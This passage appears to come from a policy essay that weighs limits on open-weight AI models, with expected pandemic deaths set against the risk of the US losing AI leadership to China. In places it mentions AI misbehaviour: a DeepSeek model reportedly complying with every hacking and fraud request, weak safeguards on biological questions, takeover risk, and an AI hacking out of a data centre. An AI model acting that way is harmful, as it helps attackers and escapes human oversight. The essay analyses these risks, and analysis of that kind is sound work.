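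Another commenter disputed the estimated harm from bioterrorism, citing a contest in which the security expert Bruce Schneier asked for plots that would let terrorists do enormous damage cheaply. Readers easily invented them, yet real terrorists seldom attempt anything of the kind. Greenblatt agreed that there are few potential bioterrorists and that this greatly reduces the risk. But he replied that his low probabilities require only a few slightly competent attempts, and nobody can be confident that the number of potential bioterrorists is low enough to rule those out. A third reader thought 0.1% was too low.

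Another reader commented that Covid-19 seemed to have made societies "dumber and more reactive". A pandemic might therefore damage human judgement just when people most needed it to manage advanced AI. If so, the three catastrophes are harder to separate, because publishing a dangerous model could increase the risk of a takeover by helping to cause a pandemic.

Greenblatt applied his method to a real release in *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results for the new OpenAI open-weight model (GPT-oss-120b)* (2025). He guessed that publishing this model would kill about 2,000 people on average, and he tentatively supported the release. He doesn't show how he reached this figure, which is a fiftieth of 100,000, but two of his beliefs would lower the estimate. He thought there was only a 25% chance that the model was capable enough to meet OpenAI's own threshold for high risk, and he thought the toll would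 be higher if other developers were as careful as OpenAI. The first belief would reduce 100,000 to 25,000. To reduce that to 2,000, about 92% of the remaining expected deaths would have to happen anyway through substitutes for the model.

### The two-sided rule for one year

Greenblatt leaves Chinese dominance out, but his estimate can go into the two-sided rule from the first section. Suppose the United States limits open weights for one year, and ignore ordinary costs, such as the inconvenience to hospitals. The limit saves some lives from pandemics and raises the chance of losing AI leadership. It does more good than harm as long as losing leadership is no worse than

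break-even loss = lives saved ÷ rise in the chance of losing leadership

The lives saved in the table come from Greenblatt's estimate, and the rises are invented for illustration.

| Rise in the chance of losing leadership | Break-even loss if the limit saves 100,000 lives | Break-even loss if foreign models replace 90% of the risk (10,000 lives saved) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 10 million deaths | 1 million deaths |
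| 0.1 points | 100 million deaths | 10 million deaths |
| 0.01 points | 1 billion deaths | 100 million deaths |

The right-hand column is more realistic for an American limit, because Greenblatt's 100,000 applies only if nobody anywhere publishes such a model. Starting from GovAI's 12,000 deaths instead gives nearly the same figures as that column if foreign models are ignored, and figures about eight times lower if they are taken into account.

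To use the table, a government has to express the loss of leadership in deaths. At 5 million dollars a life, an American economy 1% smaller for a century, which is a loss of 30 trillion dollars, is equivalent to 6 million deaths. Subjection to a dominant China, at the earlier 1,000 dollars per person per year, is equivalent to 160 million deaths over a century. Suppose every loss of the lead shrank the economy by that 1%, and one in twenty ended in subjection. The average loss would be

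6 million + (5% × 160 million) = 14 million deaths

The limit would then be worthwhile in three of the table's six cases. If foreign models replaced none of the risk the limit removed, it would be worthwhile unless it raised the chance of losing leadership by one percentage point. If they replaced 90% of it, the limit would be worthwhile only with the smallest increase in the chance of losing leadership.

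People on both sides can get the answer they want by changing what "losing" means partway through the calculation. A ban on open weights might well add 10 percentage points to the chance that Chinese models dominate the open-model market. It would be very hard to show that the ban added even 0.1 points to the chance of subjection, since the middle estimate in the earlier table put that whole risk at 0.6% over ten years. Multiplying the 10 points by the 160 million deaths combines the probability of a mild loss with the size of the worst one.

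Advocates of openness have a better case than they usually make if they keep to the mild meaning of losing AI leadership. If the ban raises the chance of losing the open-model market by 10 points and saves 10,000 lives, it breaks even when losing that market is as bad as 100,000 deaths, or 500 billion dollars. Losing the market permanently could plausibly cost the United States that much. People who mainly fear subjection may have no break-even point, because, as explained earlier, they have reason to think the ban helps against both dangers.

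### The same calculation for DNA screening

Greenblatt thinks that much better screening, with serious checks on customers, could remove most of the risk from models at this level. Suppose it removes half, or 50,000 deaths a year, but has some unforeseen effect that raises the chance of losing leadership by one in a million. Screening would then do more harm than good only if losing leadership were worse than 50 billion deaths, about six times the world's population. Foreign models hardly weaken this result, since screening works whichever model the customer used.

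Someone could still reach a loss of that size by counting every future generation that might live under a permanent dictatorship. But they would also have to count the future generations lost to a takeover, and would need some reason to think that screening DNA orders helps China at all.

Screening also weakens the case for the limit on open weights. If Congress first passes a screening law that halves the risk, the limit can save at most 50,000 lives instead of 100,000, and every break-even loss in the table falls by half. If developers also filter their training data and halve the risk again, the losses fall to a quarter of their original size. People who want to protect open models therefore have a strong reason to support the cheap safeguards, because each one reduces the benefit of the limit.

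### If the leader is careless

The table treats the two dangers as separate, but each may affect the other. If American leadership makes AI safer, as Hedlin argues, losing it would raise the risk of a pandemic. There is some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models it was compared with. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, calls the safeguards on Chinese models "consistently weak" after five such government assessments. In its starkest example, one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online fraud.

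This link is real but probably too small to change the conclusion. If Chinese leadership added 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of a pandemic for ten years, and each pandemic killed 30 million people, the expected toll would be 300,000 deaths. Adding that to the 14 million above raises the expected harm from losing leadership by about 2%.

China's models can also be dangerous even if China is behind, because a model like GLM-5.2 answers the same biological questions whatever its rank. Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, argues that Washington should judge Chinese systems by what they can do, because relative rankings breed "complacency when the U.S. lead grows and defeatism when the gap narrows".

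### If an attack leads to a backlash

The link in the other direction, from catastrophe to lost AI leadership, could matter more. A pandemic that people blamed on AI might lead the public to demand rules far harsher than any now under discussion. CNAS's *The United States Must Avoid AI's Chernobyl Moment* (2025) compares this with the reaction to nuclear accidents. In statistical analysis, the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island is associated with a 72% fall in reactor construction worldwide. After Chernobyl in 1986, countries were more than 90% less likely to build nuclear plants than before. According to the article, a slowdown after an AI disaster could let China overtake the United States.

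Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic would raise the chance of losing leadership by 20 percentage points. A limit that lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic by 0.33 points then also lowers the chance of losing leadership by

0.33 × 20% = 0.067 points

If the limit raises that chance by 0.1 points in other ways, the net rise is only 0.033 points, and the break-even loss triples from 100 million deaths to 300 million. If foreign models replace 90% of the risk the limit removes, it prevents a tenth as many pandemics, and the same correction raises the break-even loss only from 10 million deaths to 10.7 million.

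Alexander worries about a small attack that makes only a few people ill. Such an attack could strengthen the effect because it is much more likely than a pandemic and might do nearly as much political damage.

The nuclear comparison also shows why the link could be weak. Reactor construction fell around the world, but the leadership argument is about the United States' position relative to China. A pandemic would kill people in China too, and Beijing might restrict its own companies just as severely. If the attackers had used a Chinese open-weight model, American anger might fall mainly on Chinese models. The United States would lose its lead through the backlash only if Americans overreacted more than the Chinese did.

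Some safeguards may directly help the US keep its lead, as Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten. Security that stops an AI from hacking out of a data centre also makes it harder for Chinese spies to hack in, and California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report how they protect unreleased weights. Chip tags that would let governments verify a future pause would also expose chip smuggling. For these measures, as for DNA screening, the second term is zero or negative, so the size of the loss doesn't matter.

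### What one figure for replaceability hides

The table uses a single figure, 90%, for how easily attackers could find a substitute for American models. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, instead asks how long each group would take. The model has well-resourced attackers, opportunistic attackers and scattered defenders, and each group finds an adequate substitute at its own rate λ. If a group finds substitutes at a steady rate, the chance that it still has none after t years is

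e^(−λt)

Publishing the weights immediately would raise a group's chance of having the capability by a given date by the chance that it would not have found a substitute by then. In Commey's illustrative baseline, well-resourced attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find a substitute (λ = 0.95), and defenders take about 1.43 years (λ = 0.70). After one year, 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have found one on their own, so publication would add 39 percentage points for the attackers and 50 for the defenders. An amateur with no other source would gain nearly 100 points.

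Withholding a model can therefore delay defenders more than the attackers it is meant to stop, although Commey stresses that this alone doesn't make publication the better policy. But when the substitute is a Chinese model that anyone can download, amateurs get it on the same day as everyone else, so the differences between groups shrink.

Commey compares four policies: keeping the model closed, giving selected defenders early access and then publishing, publishing with safeguards, and publishing with almost no safeguards. In the baseline, early access for about 1.7 years narrowly beats immediate publication with safeguards. Across 2,048 combinations of assumptions, publishing with safeguards is the best policy in 43.6%, early access in 31.3%, closed access in 18.3% and publishing with almost no safeguards in 6.8%.

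These percentages aren't probabilities, and they depend heavily on how widely the assumptions vary. Closed access wins 7.7% of the time with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. Commey's welfare formula also has no separate term for national leadership, and the analyst has to supply the loss from a catastrophe. So even without the China question, the result depends mostly on the analyst's inputs.

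The evidence behind the model also comes mainly from cybersecurity, where a defender with early access can write a patch in days or weeks. Commey gives a formula for the chance that selected defenders are ready before attackers find a substitute and before the weights come out. In the baseline case, with a one-year head start and an average of about five months to deploy a defence, that chance is 70%. If the defence were a vaccine that took five years on average, the chance would be 12%.

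### The inputs that decide the answer

The number of people who would attempt an attack matters as much as any other input, because the lives saved rise in proportion to it. GovAI assumes that AI would increase the number of people able to engineer a virus from 89,000 to 981,000, and that each year about 0.3 in a million biology PhDs and 0.06 in a million science graduates would try to make one. If the true rates are ten times lower, the break-even losses are ten times lower too. The historical record supports the sceptics. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that biological attacks are extremely rare, even though the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and medicine a year. Greenblatt and GovAI can answer that the people AI would newly enable are a different and far larger group, but nobody has data on their intentions.

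Beijing could lower replaceability by itself. In July 2026, Reuters reported that China's commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models, including by barring public release, according to CNAS (2026). If such a rule cut replaceability from 90% to 50%, an American limit would save 50,000 lives instead of 10,000, and every figure in the right-hand column would rise fivefold. The rule would also weaken the case against an American limit, which relies on high replaceability.

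Nobody has published an estimate of how much a limit on open weights would raise the chance of losing leadership. Sacks writes as if regulation had a large effect, while Alexander thinks even the direction of the effect is uncertain for the safety rules he considered, which did not include a ban on open weights. People do publicly disagree about the size of the lead. Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic puts it at six to nine months and says it "really matters" for national security, according to Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*. A columnist at Semafor found Kimi K3 so disappointing in practice that he saw no threat to American companies or security. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, warned in Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) that China may have very good models it has never released,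 and that it is "arrogant and foolish" to assume otherwise. If he is right, part of the lead may already be gone, and a limit on open weights could not have caused that loss.

People's tolerance for risk also affects how they weigh the ordinary benefits that the table leaves out. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so researchers in poor countries depend on published weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), such benefits may outweigh the added risk for models too weak to be dangerous, but even that depends on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate.

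How bad people think it would be to lose AI leadership depends on how powerful they expect AI to become. In Krishnan's mundane scenario, losing leaves America somewhat poorer. Equating that loss with 6 million deaths is generous, and a limit that raised the chance of losing by 0.1 percentage points would be worth adopting in both columns of the table. In his other scenario, the loss is permanent and equivalent to 160 million deaths or more, so the same limit would not be worth adopting in either column. But people who expect AI that powerful also have the most reason to fear a takeover. At Greenblatt's 1.6 billion expected deaths, a relative change of one part in 1,600 in takeover risk matters as much as adding 0.6 percentage points to the chance of subjection.
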